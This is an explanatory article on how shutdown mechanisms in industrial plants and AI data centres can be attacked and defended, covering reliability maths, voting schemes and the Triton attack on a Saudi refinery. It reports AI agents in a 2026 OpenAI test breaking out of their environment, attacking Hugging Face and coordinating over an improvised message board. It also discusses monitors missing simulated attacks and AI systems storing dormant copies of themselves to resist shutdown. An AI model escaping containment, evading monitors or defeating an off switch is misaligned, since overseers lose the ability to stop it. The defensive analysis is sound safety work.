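# Cyberattacks and the off switch: how shutdown of AI data centres and power systems can be defeated and defended

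## What a shutdown mechanism does and who might attack it

A shutdown mechanism stops a machine, or puts it in another safe state, when the machine becomes dangerous or when someone in charge gives the order. Refineries, power stations and railways have relied on such mechanisms for generations, and companies that run large artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now building their own. Older mechanisms were mostly wires, springs and valves, but many newer ones include computers and network connections, which an intruder can tamper with remotely. A mechanism that copes well with worn parts and tired operators may therefore also face deliberate attacks.

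The shutdown function is the equipment and people that bring a system to its safe state when a dangerous condition appears or an order arrives. It includes people because in many plants a person still reads the alarm and decides what to do. The safe state is the condition in which the system can do no further harm. A workshop saw is safe once it is off, but a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after the chain reaction has ended because its fuel keeps giving off heat. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators that the cooling depended on, and the reactor cores overheated.

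### Seven steps to stop a pump

Suppose a pump circulates cooling water through a building, and one of its bearings starts to wear out and overheat. Stopping the pump before it seizes or catches fire takes seven steps, which together make up the shutdown chain:

1. Detect: a temperature sensor on the bearing registers the rise.
2. Decide: a controller compares the reading with a limit that an engineer has set, or an operator looks at the reading and makes a judgement.
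3. Order: the controller or the operator issues a stop command.
4. Transmit: the command travels to the pump's power supply, over a wire of its own or over a shared network.
5. Act: a switch opens and the motor loses its current.
6. Confirm: a separate measurement, of motor current or shaft speed, shows that the pump really has stopped.
7. Stay off: a lock prevents a restart until somebody has replaced the bearing.

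Confirmation and the lock are easy to neglect because the pump usually stops when the switch opens. Without confirmation, operators may trust a screen that reads "stopped" while the shaft is still turning. An automatic restart then runs the pump on the same bad bearing if there is no lock to prevent it.

AI companies have a similar chain, with people in the middle. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A monitoring tool had raised an alert weeks earlier, on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Responders traced the alert to agents (AI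 models that carry out long tasks on their own) that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Detection had worked, but the on-call staff concluded that the test could continue.

OpenAI has since changed the decision step. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, though this is a hindsight judgement about one known case.

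Detection remains weak elsewhere too. Anthropic, a rival developer, ran its own monitors ten times against 40 specially designed simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitors caught only eight every time. A thermometer on a bearing detects overheating far more reliably. The act step is also harder for an AI system than for a pump, because there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios put it, when a large system runs on many computers at once.

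### The equipment

NIST, the US standards agency, describes the basic arrangement of an industrial control system in its 2023 guide. Sensors measure something physical. A controller, usually a small rugged computer, compares the measurements with set values and sends commands to actuators, which are the valves, switches and motors that do the physical work. A circuit breaker is an actuator, a switch that can interrupt the current to a motor or a whole building. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens the breaker when they leave the safe range. Many modern relays are small networked computers with local programming that lets them act without instructions from a control centre.

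Data centres, where AI systems run, have equipment to prevent unwanted stops. A battery backup takes over as soon as mains power fails, typically for some minutes. In that time a standby generator, usually a diesel engine, starts up, and it can run for as long as it has fuel. Anyone who hopes to stop an AI system by cutting its mains power also has to cut off both backups. The building management system, often run from one central computer, controls ventilation, fire protection, lighting, door locks and the constant cooling that servers need. NIST notes that when cooling fails, some processors shut themselves down to avoid damage, but others keep running with intermittent errors, restart repeatedly or break permanently. Overheating is therefore an unreliable way to shut computers down, and it can destroy them.

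Information technology (IT) handles data such as email, accounts and customer records. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. IT staff worry first about the secrecy and accuracy of data, and can usually restart a faulty machine with little planning. OT staff worry first about safety, and may have to plan an outage weeks ahead. OT equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment. Much of it dates from a time when nobody expected strangers on the network, so many OT protocols have no authentication, and a device using them obeys any correctly formed command regardless of who sent it.

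Routine IT practices can do harm in an industrial plant, even when no attacker is involved. At NASA, a security patch and the accompanying reboot caused a large engineering oven to stop running. A fire followed and destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot had also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours. A data centre contains both IT, in the server racks, and OT, which supplies the power and cooling.

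### Who might attack, and from where

The starting position of an attacker matters as much as skill, since it determines which steps of the chain are within reach.

A state attacker usually starts with no access and makes up for it with money, staff and patience. In 2013 an Iranian computer security company gained remote access to the computer controlling the Bowman Dam in Rye, New York. US prosecutors later tied the intrusion to work for the Iranian government. The intruders could see the water level, the temperature and the status of the sluice gate, but they could not move the gate because it happened to be disconnected for maintenance.

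Criminal groups also start from outside, and generally want money. They usually get in through the office network, using a deceptive email or a neglected remote-access account. In May 2021 the group Darkside used an old remote-access profile to get into Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, and encrypted its office computers. NIST records no evidence that the attack directly affected the operational technology, but Colonial shut down more than 5,500 miles of pipeline to contain any damage. The attackers caused this shutdown without touching a shutdown function, because the people at the decide step no longer trusted their own systems.

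NIST defines an insider as someone inside the security perimeter who has authorised access and uses it in a way that the people who granted it did not approve. Former insiders no longer have that access, but they may still know enough to attack the system. In 2000 one former insider, who had worked for an Australian maker of manufacturing software and been turned down for a job by the local government, used a radio transmitter on as many as 46 occasions to interfere with the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire. About 264,000 gallons of raw sewage ended up in rivers and parks.

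An AI system outside its operators' control is the most unusual of the four attackers because it starts inside what the operators want to stop. They have already given it computing power, and often passwords, tools and a network connection. It may be able to read the logs its monitors depend on, or reach the machines that would relay the shutdown order. Axios reports that during the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also got into the environment of a Modal Labs customer and a user's account at another service. Stopping the original test would not by itself have shown what they had left elsewhere. The 2023 guide's list of adversaries includes nations, criminal groups, insiders and terrorists, but not AI systems. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026 with its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments*.

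### Two opposite aims, one way in

An attacker might trigger a shutdown to black out a city, halt a factory or take a competitor's data centre offline. An attacker might also block a shutdown to keep a system running when it should stop. Whatever the cause, engineers call an unneeded shutdown a spurious trip, and they call it a failure on demand when a needed shutdown does not happen. In 2014 hackers disrupted the controls of a German steel mill so badly that staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly, and public accounts described the damage as "massive".

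Forcing a shutdown and preventing one often require the same access. An intruder who can change the temperature limit in the pump's controller can set it so low that the pump trips during normal operation, or so high that it never trips. NIST classes both as "manipulation of control", which covers altered instructions, altered alarm thresholds and unauthorised commands, and which can lead to a premature shutdown or damaged equipment.

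The 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant shows that the same intrusion can cause an unnecessary shutdown or prevent a necessary one. Intruders reached the plant's safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, controllers and actuators whose only task is to bring the plant to a safe state. Malware now known as Triton interfered with the controllers, which use three processors that check one another. The processors found mismatched code, and the system shut the plant down safely, although no fault in the chemical process required it. If the code had passed the check, the intruders might have left the plant running with no working protection. Investigators therefore can't infer the intruders' purpose from the first visible effect, and a defence against only one of the two aims leaves the plant exposed to the other.

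### Accidents and opponents

Most shutdown functions are designed for accidents. Their designers estimate how often a sensor fails or a valve sticks, then add spares until the chance of everything failing together is small enough. This works because faults in separate parts mostly happen independently, so two sensors seldom wear out in the same week. But an intruder can disable both at once and choose when to do it. NIST therefore warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack.

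Even without an attack, backups can fail together if they depend on the same thing. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 2006, two water pumps failed after their controllers stopped responding, and the operators had to shut down a reactor by hand. The controllers were duplicated, but both were on the same network, and later tests found that heavy traffic crashed them. A shared weakness like this may go unnoticed for years before it causes an accident, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

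*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. Loss of control means that human oversight no longer constrains an AI system. The paper uses the narrower definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face incident, whose immediate consequences were limited, would probably not meet this definition. Accidental loss of control comes from the way systems are arranged. For example, trading or scheduling agents might interact faster than people can supervise them, or many agents might compete for electricity or money and drain the supply. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control.

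Accidents and adversaries call for different kinds of stop. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, the paper's term for automatic, prearranged interruptions that people can quickly reset, such as a stock exchange's trading halt. These suit accidents because the trouble ends once the connection between the systems is cut. An adversary "adapts and works against" the response, so for attacks the paper recommends escalating measures that people authorise step by step and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

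The difference is clearest at the last step of the chain, "stay off". A quick reset works only if the cause has passed. If an AI system has stored dormant copies of itself on other machines, lifting the restrictions brings back the original threat, and the system may have learned from its first attempt. Gruetzemacher therefore wants operators to neutralise the threat before they restore anything. The argument rests on an analogy with computer security and crisis planning, and the paper does not test it, but the logic holds for any opponent that can wait.

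Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not cover how to tell the two cases apart while an alarm is sounding. The Hugging Face incident fits neither category neatly. Observers quoted by Booth saw it as the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, disagreed, saying "It's not gone rogue." He said the agent did what it was asked to do, and cheated. Both descriptions may be right, since a system doesn't need hostile intentions to get around a barrier. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that staying in operation can help a system finish almost any task, even if survival is not part of its goal. The system's motive matters less to the designer of an off switch than whether the system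 can get around the switch.

One of Gruetzemacher's design rules is that if an accident or attack compromises the stopping mechanism, the default should be disconnection. This prevents an AI system from keeping itself running by disabling the mechanism, but it also lets a saboteur cause an outage by damaging it.

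## Failing to stop and stopping without cause

Disconnection by default, like many other design choices, makes a shutdown more likely both when a system needs one and when it doesn't. Engineers therefore measure the two kinds of failure separately. They measure missed shutdowns, called failures on demand, by the probability that the system won't shut down when it needs to. They measure unneeded shutdowns, called spurious trips, by a rate, such as one in ten years, because these can happen at any time.

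Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, illustrates the conflict with two shutdown valves in series on a pipeline, both normally open. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so the shutdown fails only if both stick. But either can also close without cause, so the second valve adds a source of spurious trips. For a similar pair of devices, Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) calculates that the second device cuts the probability of failure on demand from 0.033 to 0.0014 but doubles the rate of spurious trips. The same conflict arises with a single sensor, because a lower temperature limit catches a failing bearing sooner but may also stop a sound pump on a hot afternoon.

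Spurious trips interrupt production, and each restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. They also reduce operators' trust in the shutdown function. Ye warns that operators who see too many spurious trips may bypass the function, sometimes permanently, and a bypassed function will fail whenever it is needed. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from the British standards body, lists spurious or excessive tripping among the conditions that can lead staff to improvise changes. An attacker who can cause false trips might therefore repeat them until staff switch off the protection themselves. The chipmaker Nvidia objects to kill switches in its processors partly because attackers could misuse them.

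### Safety integrity levels

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out how reliable a shutdown function has to be. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety equipment in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. Both grade each function by a safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, the levels are:

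| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The scale stops at one failure in 100,000 demands. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), treats this as the best that a single, relatively complex system can currently achieve.

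A company chooses the level by working out how much risk a plant's other protections leave, usually with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Suppose the cooling of a chemical reactor fails once every ten years, and the relief valve meant to release the pressure sticks one time in 50. Without further protection, the reactor would burst about once in 500 years. If the company will accept only one such accident in 100,000 years, the shutdown function may fail at most one time in 200 when it is needed, which calls for SIL 2. A higher level is not always better, because too much risk reduction can raise costs and constrain the operation of the plant, as BSI points out.

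LOPA multiplies probabilities, and the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

### One channel and two

A channel is one complete path from a sensor to a switch or valve. The failures that matter most are dangerous ones that nobody notices, such as a valve that has rusted open but looks normal until someone tries to close it. Let λ be the rate of these failures per hour, and T the number of hours between tests.

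Just after a test, the channel works. The probability that it has failed unnoticed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. This probability rises in a nearly straight line from zero after one test to λT just before the next. Since a demand may come at any point along the line, the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average height of the line:

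PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Lundteigen and Rausand reach the same result in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* by counting downtime. On average, a hidden failure happens halfway through the test interval, so the channel is down for T/2 hours before a test reveals the failure. Faults that the equipment reports automatically add much less downtime, because the channel is down only until it is repaired.

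If λ is one failure in a million hours, or about one in 114 years, and T is 8,760 hours (one year), then λT is 0.00876 and the average is about 0.0044, or one missed demand in 228. This is good enough for SIL 2 and just meets the requirement for the reactor in the example above. Testing twice a year would halve the average without any new equipment.

Now add a second, identical channel and let either one stop the process. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both are down t hours after a test is (λt)², which averages out at (λT)²/3. But some events disable both channels at once, for example a flood, a bad batch of parts or a technician who makes the same calibration error twice. These are common-cause failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that they can undo the benefit of redundancy. The usual model assumes that a fixed fraction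 β of all failures is of this kind:

PFD ≈ (λT)²/3 + βλT/2

With β at 5%, the first term comes to about 0.000026 and the second to about 0.000219. The total is about 0.00025, or one missed demand in roughly 4,000. (Ye's version multiplies the first term by (1 − β)², to avoid counting the shared failures twice, but this changes the total by only about 1%.)

The second channel makes the shutdown about 18 times as reliable and moves it from SIL 2 to SIL 3. Nearly 90% of the remaining failure probability comes from the common-cause term, although only one failure in 20 has a common cause. A third channel would hardly help, because it would shrink only the independent term, to (λT)³/4, which is less than one in a million, and leave the total at about 0.00022. Halving β brings the two-channel figure down to about 0.00014, so a designer with two channels gains more by making them less alike than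 by adding a third.

### When the fault is deliberate

The values of λ and β come from experience with parts that wear out, jam or corrode. BSI warns that statistics on past component failures do not generally describe how digital technology fails, especially under attack. Langner (2017) criticises the habit of ending the analysis after checking that no single component failure can cause a disaster. Analysts leave out combinations of failures because nobody has seen them happen, but Langner argues that these combinations are the logical choice for an attacker.

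If engineers program both channels from one workstation, an intruder who controls it can alter both in the same way at the same time. Every failure the intruder causes is then a common-cause failure, so β is effectively 1. The independent term in Ye's version of the formula disappears, leaving λT/2, which is 0.0044, the same as for a single channel.

Even 0.0044 is too optimistic, because λ includes only accidental faults. If the intruder has already disabled both channels, the probability of failure on demand is close to 1. The averaging is also invalid, because it assumes that dangerous conditions arise at random, independently of the equipment's state. An attacker can corrupt the channels the day after a test, almost a year before the next one, and then create the dangerous condition.

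Shared weaknesses of this sort are common. Bao, Shorthill and Zhang observe that most redundant designs for digital safety systems in nuclear plants use similar platforms or software. In *CYBER and IEC61511* (2021), de Salis, who helps to write the standards, recommends using different kinds of safeguard, because a technique that gets an attacker through one will also work on another like it. De Salis notes that a hacker can falsify an automated pressure alarm, or the display that the operator checks it against, but cannot reach a mechanical relief valve through a network. Two brands of controller offer less protection than they seem to if the same workstation can reprogram both.

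### Voting under attack

Many plants try to limit both kinds of failure by using several channels with a voting rule. In a k-of-n arrangement, the process stops when at least k of the n channels signal a trip. With 2-of-3 voting, for instance, one faulty sensor cannot stop the plant on its own or prevent the other two from stopping it.

Lundteigen and Rausand show that a shutdown system that needs trip signals from k of its n channels fails on demand once n − k + 1 channels have failed. They count random faults, but the result also applies to sabotage, since a voting circuit handles a corrupted signal just like a faulty one. An attacker who silences m channels leaves n − m, which can still stop the process if there are at least k of them. Blocking a shutdown therefore takes n − k + 1 corrupted channels, while k false trip signals are enough to cause one.

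The table below compares three common arrangements, using the same λ, T and β as before. The figures for spurious trips come from Ye's formulas, with 5% of those faults also assumed to have a common cause.

| Arrangement | Channels to corrupt to block a shutdown | Channels to corrupt to cause a shutdown | PFD from random faults | Spurious trips from random faults, compared with one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
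| 1-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0.00025 | 2 times as many |
| 2-of-2 | 1 | 2 | 0.0088 | about one-twentieth |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.0003 | about one-twentieth |

The number of channels an attacker must corrupt to cause a shutdown and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1, where n is the total number of channels. With a fixed total, raising one number lowers the other by the same amount, so raising both requires more channels. For example, preventing any two corrupted channels from causing or blocking a shutdown takes five channels with 3-of-5 voting. However, BSI advises against excessive redundancy and recommends keeping systems as simple as their function allows.

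An attacker who corrupts one channel of a 2-of-3 system causes no visible change, but can choose whether to make the system more prone to false shutdowns or to missed ones. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that, with ordinary faults, a channel stuck in the tripped position turns the system into 1-of-2, so one more false signal will stop the plant. A channel stuck in the running position turns it into 2-of-2, so one more channel that fails to signal will block a shutdown. Comparing the channels may expose the intruder before they corrupt a second one, as it did with Triton.

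These counts also assume that the attacker must corrupt each channel separately. If one workstation can alter all three, corrupting three is no harder than corrupting one. An attacker can also target other parts of the shutdown chain. Ye describes a pipeline with three pressure sensors in a 2-of-3 vote, a single controller and two shutdown valves, either of which can stop the flow. An intruder could block the shutdown by falsifying two sensors or by corrupting only the controller.

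People can also be channels. Before the Hugging Face breach, stopping OpenAI's test required both an alert from the monitoring tool and agreement from the on-call staff, in effect a 2-of-2 vote. One mistaken judgement was enough to block the stop. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, staff indecision counts as a vote to stop.

### Weapons that must always work and never go off by mistake

In most plants a spurious trip does less harm than a failure on demand, so designers can accept a few more spurious trips in return for fewer failures on demand. With nuclear weapons, however, governments that rely on deterrence regard both kinds of failure as intolerable. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes this "always/never dilemma", in which the weapons should always launch when the proper authority gives the order, and never otherwise. A weapon that does not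 launch on a valid order is a failure on demand, and an unauthorised launch corresponds to a spurious trip.

Nuclear safeguards shift risk between the two kinds of failure, as voting does. One such safeguard is the permissive action link, which War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes as a code that someone must enter correctly before the warhead arms. It works like a second channel in a 2-of-2 vote. A thief or rogue officer can't arm a warhead without the code, but neither can a loyal crew if an enemy has cut the communications it needs to receive it. Delegating authority to commanders has the opposite effect. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* recounts how President Eisenhower's administration faced the need to authorise the use of nuclear weapons in advance, without knowing exactly when or how commanders would use them. Delegation allows a force to respond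 after an attack on its leaders, but it also increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war. Arceneaux argues that early delegation in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses a declared red line.

A state could keep tight control in peacetime and loosen it in a crisis, but an opponent can influence the timing. Press (2019) warns in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that states with vulnerable command and communication systems may take risky steps to protect their arsenals. An opponent who merely seems able to cut the link between leaders and weapons could thus push a government to loosen control, raising the risk of an unauthorised launch. War on the Rocks doubts that any command system can combine the flexibility that war demands with tight control. It recommends that the United States rely less on limited nuclear strikes, which would reduce the need for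 the command system to do both at once.

A shutdown function differs from a weapon's controls in how it should respond to a broken link. A weapon should stay inert, because doing nothing is the safest thing it can do without an order, whereas a dangerous machine keeps running without orders, so a broken link may be a reason to stop it. The problem of delegation is much the same, though. The Carnegie Endowment's book argues that defenders against cyberattacks may also need some authority in advance, because events can move too fast for them to ask permission. Operators who have to call an executive before they can stop a system face the same problem.

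### Faults and attacks in one assessment

Safety engineers and security specialists have traditionally assessed the same plant separately, but the standards now require them to take some account of each other. Clause 8.2.4 of IEC 61511 requires a security assessment of the safety system, as de Salis explains, but does not prescribe a method. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards. It sets no other security requirements and refers engineers to IEC 62443, a separate series on the security of industrial control systems. In the mailing-list post *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a participant in the revision complained that an earlier draft had "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity. The current wording goes a little further than that draft did. The 61508 Association expects the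 finished edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

Industry bodies give more detailed guidance. Bassett (2025), in *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle*, summarises a 2024 technical report from the International Society of Automation, which recommends that safety and security assessments run side by side from the first risk assessment to decommissioning. Bassett notes that attacks can have consequences that a traditional analysis would miss. NAMUR, a German association of companies that use automation in the process industries, has revised its risk assessment, which now covers plants where ordinary control and safety functions share a controller or a programming station (*NA163 IT Security Risk Assessment for Safety-Related PCT Equipment has been revised*, 2024).

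Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, go furthest and put faults and attacks into one equation. They start from the data link that many plants have between the ordinary control system and the safety system. An intruder can attack the safety system directly, with probability a, or can take over the control system, with probability b, and then cross the link, with probability c. The probability that the safety system falls to an attack is then

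a + bc − abc

where the last term avoids counting the same case twice. For a test installation at Qatar University, a simulated chemical reactor with a full plant control system, they estimated b at about 0.033. Suppose direct attacks are impossible and only one intruder in ten manages to cross the link. The safety system would still fall with a probability of 0.0033, about 13 times the figure for random faults in the two-channel example. In each of those cases the intruder also holds the control system, so the layer that should keep the reactor steady fails together with the layer that should shut it down. Treating the two failures as independent would put the probability of losing both at about 0.0001, which is 30 times too low.

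The equation also shows that better hardware cannot make up for poor security. For the reactor discussed earlier, the shutdown function's failure probability could be no higher than 0.005. If an attack had a 0.01 probability of disabling that function, it would exceed the limit even if the equipment never broke down.

The main objection is the lack of data, which De Salis maintains limits any assessment of cyberattack to a qualitative one at present. Tantawy and colleagues concede that there are no agreed data comparable to those for component failures. They based their estimates on a public database of software vulnerabilities and on their experience of attacking the test installation, and they offer the values only as an illustration. More data might not solve the problem. The failure rate of a valve depends mostly on the valve and its surroundings, but the probability of an attack also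 depends on who has a reason to attack, and it can change overnight when someone publishes a new vulnerability.

Safety engineering already has one such gap. The IEC draft states that the probability of systematic failures, such as those caused by design errors, "cannot in general be quantified", yet it lets a manufacturer claim a target figure after following all the prescribed practices. Kosmowski (2019) proposes something similar for attacks. Engineers would first determine the SIL, then validate it against a security level from IEC 62443, which ranks defences by the capability of the attacker they should withstand. This avoids inventing a probability, but a shutdown function's rating of one failure in 1,000 demands may then exclude attacks entirely.

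Engineers can still use Cyber LOPA without a trustworthy estimate by working backwards from the target. In the single-channel example, random faults account for 0.0044 of the permitted 0.005, leaving roughly 0.0006 for attacks, or about one chance in 1,600. No one can measure whether a given controller meets that figure. But if an intruder could reach the controller from the office network, an engineer would find it hard to justify claiming so low a probability, and would have good reason to change the design.

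## Keeping the shutdown path separate from the system it stops

An engineer who finds that an intruder could reach the shutdown controller from the office network will usually try to separate the two. Two parts of a plant are independent when the failure of one leaves the other just as likely to work as before. Devices in separate cabinets are often independent when the failures are mechanical, such as worn bearings and stuck valves. Independence is harder to achieve against an attacker, because the access that lets an intruder disable the plant's ordinary controls must not also help them disable the shutdown.

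### Five forms of independence

Engineers call several different arrangements "independent". The table shows each one for the cooling pump described earlier, where an ordinary controller runs the pump and a shutdown function stops it when a bearing overheats.

| Form of independence | What it means for the pump | What could still defeat both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware | The shutdown function has its own sensor, controller and switch | An intruder who can reach both controllers over one network |
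| Separate networks | No cable or radio link joins the two controllers | A laptop or memory stick that staff carry from one to the other |
| Different suppliers | Two companies make the two controllers | A flaw in software that both companies bought from a third |
| Different physical principles | A metal strip that bends with heat opens the switch, without a computer | A fire, or a person with a screwdriver |
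| Different staff and credentials | The people who program the pump cannot log in to the shutdown controller | A central password system that controls both logins |

A plant can have separate hardware, separate networks or separate credentials without having the other two. Controllers from two suppliers may share a network, and one engineer may hold the passwords to two unconnected networks. The Saudi plant in the 2017 Triton attack had separate hardware for its shutdown function, but intruders could reach that hardware from the internet by moving from one network to the next. Separate credentials matter especially when the system to be stopped is an AI that already holds passwords to its operators' network.

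### The Triton attack

Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, note that no company has identified itself as the victim. E&E News used internal documents and interviews to identify the victim as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea coast.

One control system ran the plant from day to day. Separate safety controllers, sold by the French company Schneider Electric as Triconex, monitored the burners and the sulphur recovery unit, which handles hydrogen sulphide, a gas that can explode and can kill people who breathe it. If the controllers detected danger, they shut the process down without human approval.

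The intruders started in the office network, moved to the plant's control network and took over the engineering workstation that staff used to program the safety controllers. E&E News blames a badly configured firewall. US prosecutors allege that the intruders used stolen credentials and went through a server that stored the plant's operating history, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. The indictment does not explain how they first got into the office network.

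Accounts differ on how long this took. Prosecutors date the campaign from May 2017. But Miller, Brubaker and colleagues at FireEye, the security company that investigated the attack, found in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the intruders had spent almost a year in the plant's networks before they reached the workstation. Both accounts could be right if other members of the group broke in before the man prosecutors charged.

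Each safety controller also had a physical key switch and accepted new programs only while the key was in the "program" position. Staff had left at least six controllers in that position. Rhysider, who interviewed several of the investigators for the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, says that turning a key back meant a ten-minute walk from the control room. Operators saw alerts about the keys every day and cleared them.

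On a Saturday in June 2017, a safety controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Schneider's specialists tested the controller on site and then in their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. Prosecutors allege that the intruders had installed an early version of their malware, and that the safety system detected it and began a shutdown within minutes.

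The second trip came at 7:43 p.m. on Friday, August 4, during the Saudi weekend, when few engineers were on site. Six controllers failed together, although the control room staff saw nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. The plant stayed down for more than a week.

The trips were safe because the designers had made each controller stop the process if it found an internal fault, whatever the cause. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, which several controllers detected as an anomaly. The exact trigger is still uncertain. Andrea Carcano, a founder of the security company Nozomi Networks, wrote in Threatpost that one of a controller's three processors raised an alarm and all three then began the shutdown. He could not tell whether installing the malware or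 a later command had caused the alarm.

The plant's staff at first treated the August trip as a mechanical problem. Then they saw in the logs that someone had sent unapproved changes to the controllers on a Friday night, and they found an unauthorised remote session on the workstation. They called in outside specialists. One of them, Julian Gutmanis, told Rhysider that he had suspected an insider and was not thinking of a remote attack. His colleague Naser Aldossary noticed a folder on the workstation named after a printer manufacturer, and learned from an engineer that the plant had none of that company's printers. The team copied the contents of the workstation, including the malware, shortly before the intruders deleted their tools.

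Removing the intruders was harder. The plant changed its passwords and began texting login codes to employees, but the intruders altered phone numbers in the company's contact lists and captured the codes. The FBI reports that they later got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

In March 2022 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. The charges, which remain unproven, are conspiring and attempting to damage an energy facility and conspiring to commit computer fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, Gladkikh and others designed malware to stop a plant's safety systems from working while the plant seemed to run normally. Prosecutors say the group also tried and failed in 2018 to break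 into the computers of a US company that owned similar refineries.

### The missing last stage

Investigators found the tool that gave the intruders control of the safety system, but they found no program for using that control. Marina Krotofil, who analysed the malware for FireEye, described it to Rhysider as a passive implant that sat in a controller's memory and waited for a command.

FireEye considered three possible aims. The intruders might have wanted to cause needless shutdowns that cost the owner money, or to keep the plant running in an unsafe state. Or they might have planned to disable the protection and create the dangerous condition themselves, for example by releasing hydrogen sulphide.

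Causing needless shutdowns is the intruders' least likely aim. SANS, a security training organisation, argues that the ordinary control system would have been an easier target for anyone who only wanted to stop the plant. The intruders' behaviour supports this view, because they worked at night and at weekends to avoid notice and came back with revised malware after the June trip had already caused a shutdown. Dan Scali, who led FireEye's investigation, told Insurance Journal (2017) that they had probably tripped the plant by accident while learning how the safety system worked.

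It is harder to establish whether the intruders meant to cause an explosion. In its first public assessment, quoted in The Washington Times (2017), FireEye had only "moderate confidence" that they were developing the ability to cause physical damage. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later judged it "very likely" in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) that somebody had developed a companion tool for the ordinary control system, but no such tool had come to light. Miller and colleagues found that the intruders had a foothold on that system but did not tamper with it or use it to study the plant's operations. Some observers told E&E News that the plant may have been a practice site for attacks elsewhere.

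The missing tool is weak evidence that the intruders meant no harm because, as SANS points out, someone who has disabled the protection can also wait for the process to become dangerous on its own.

### Where the separation failed

The argument that the plant's safety system was not independent has four premises:

1. The safety controllers were separate devices from the ordinary control system.
2. Staff programmed them from a workstation that an intruder could reach from the office network.
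3. While the key was in the program position, a controller accepted new programs from that workstation without checking who had sent them.
4. The same intruders had a foothold on the ordinary control system.

One group could therefore attack the controls and the protection together, even though the safety controllers were independent of ordinary faults and would have kept working if a pump broke or a control computer failed.

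The safety system stopped the plant both times, partly because of its self-checks but more because of the intruders' programming errors. CISA tested a version of the malware with its known bugs fixed and was able to run programs of its own choosing on a controller. Carcano's team at Nozomi built a small test rig in which a Triconex controller managed a compressor as it inflated and deflated a balloon, then used the malware's functions to make the compressor overfill the balloon until it burst. The intruders were also making progress. By the prosecutors' account, the safety system caught the first version within minutes, but the second had copied itself to other controllers over a period of hours before the plant tripped.

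### One-way links, keys and workstations

A one-way data link has a transmitter on one side, a receiver on the other and nothing that can carry a signal back. If data can only leave the safety system, managers can monitor its temperatures and alarms from the office, but nobody there can send it a command. The FBI recommends such a link for any application that needs data from a safety system, and CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) recommends one-way links "whenever possible" to block access from outside. At the Saudi plant, a one-way link would have blocked the intruders' route to the workstation, unless another connection bypassed it.

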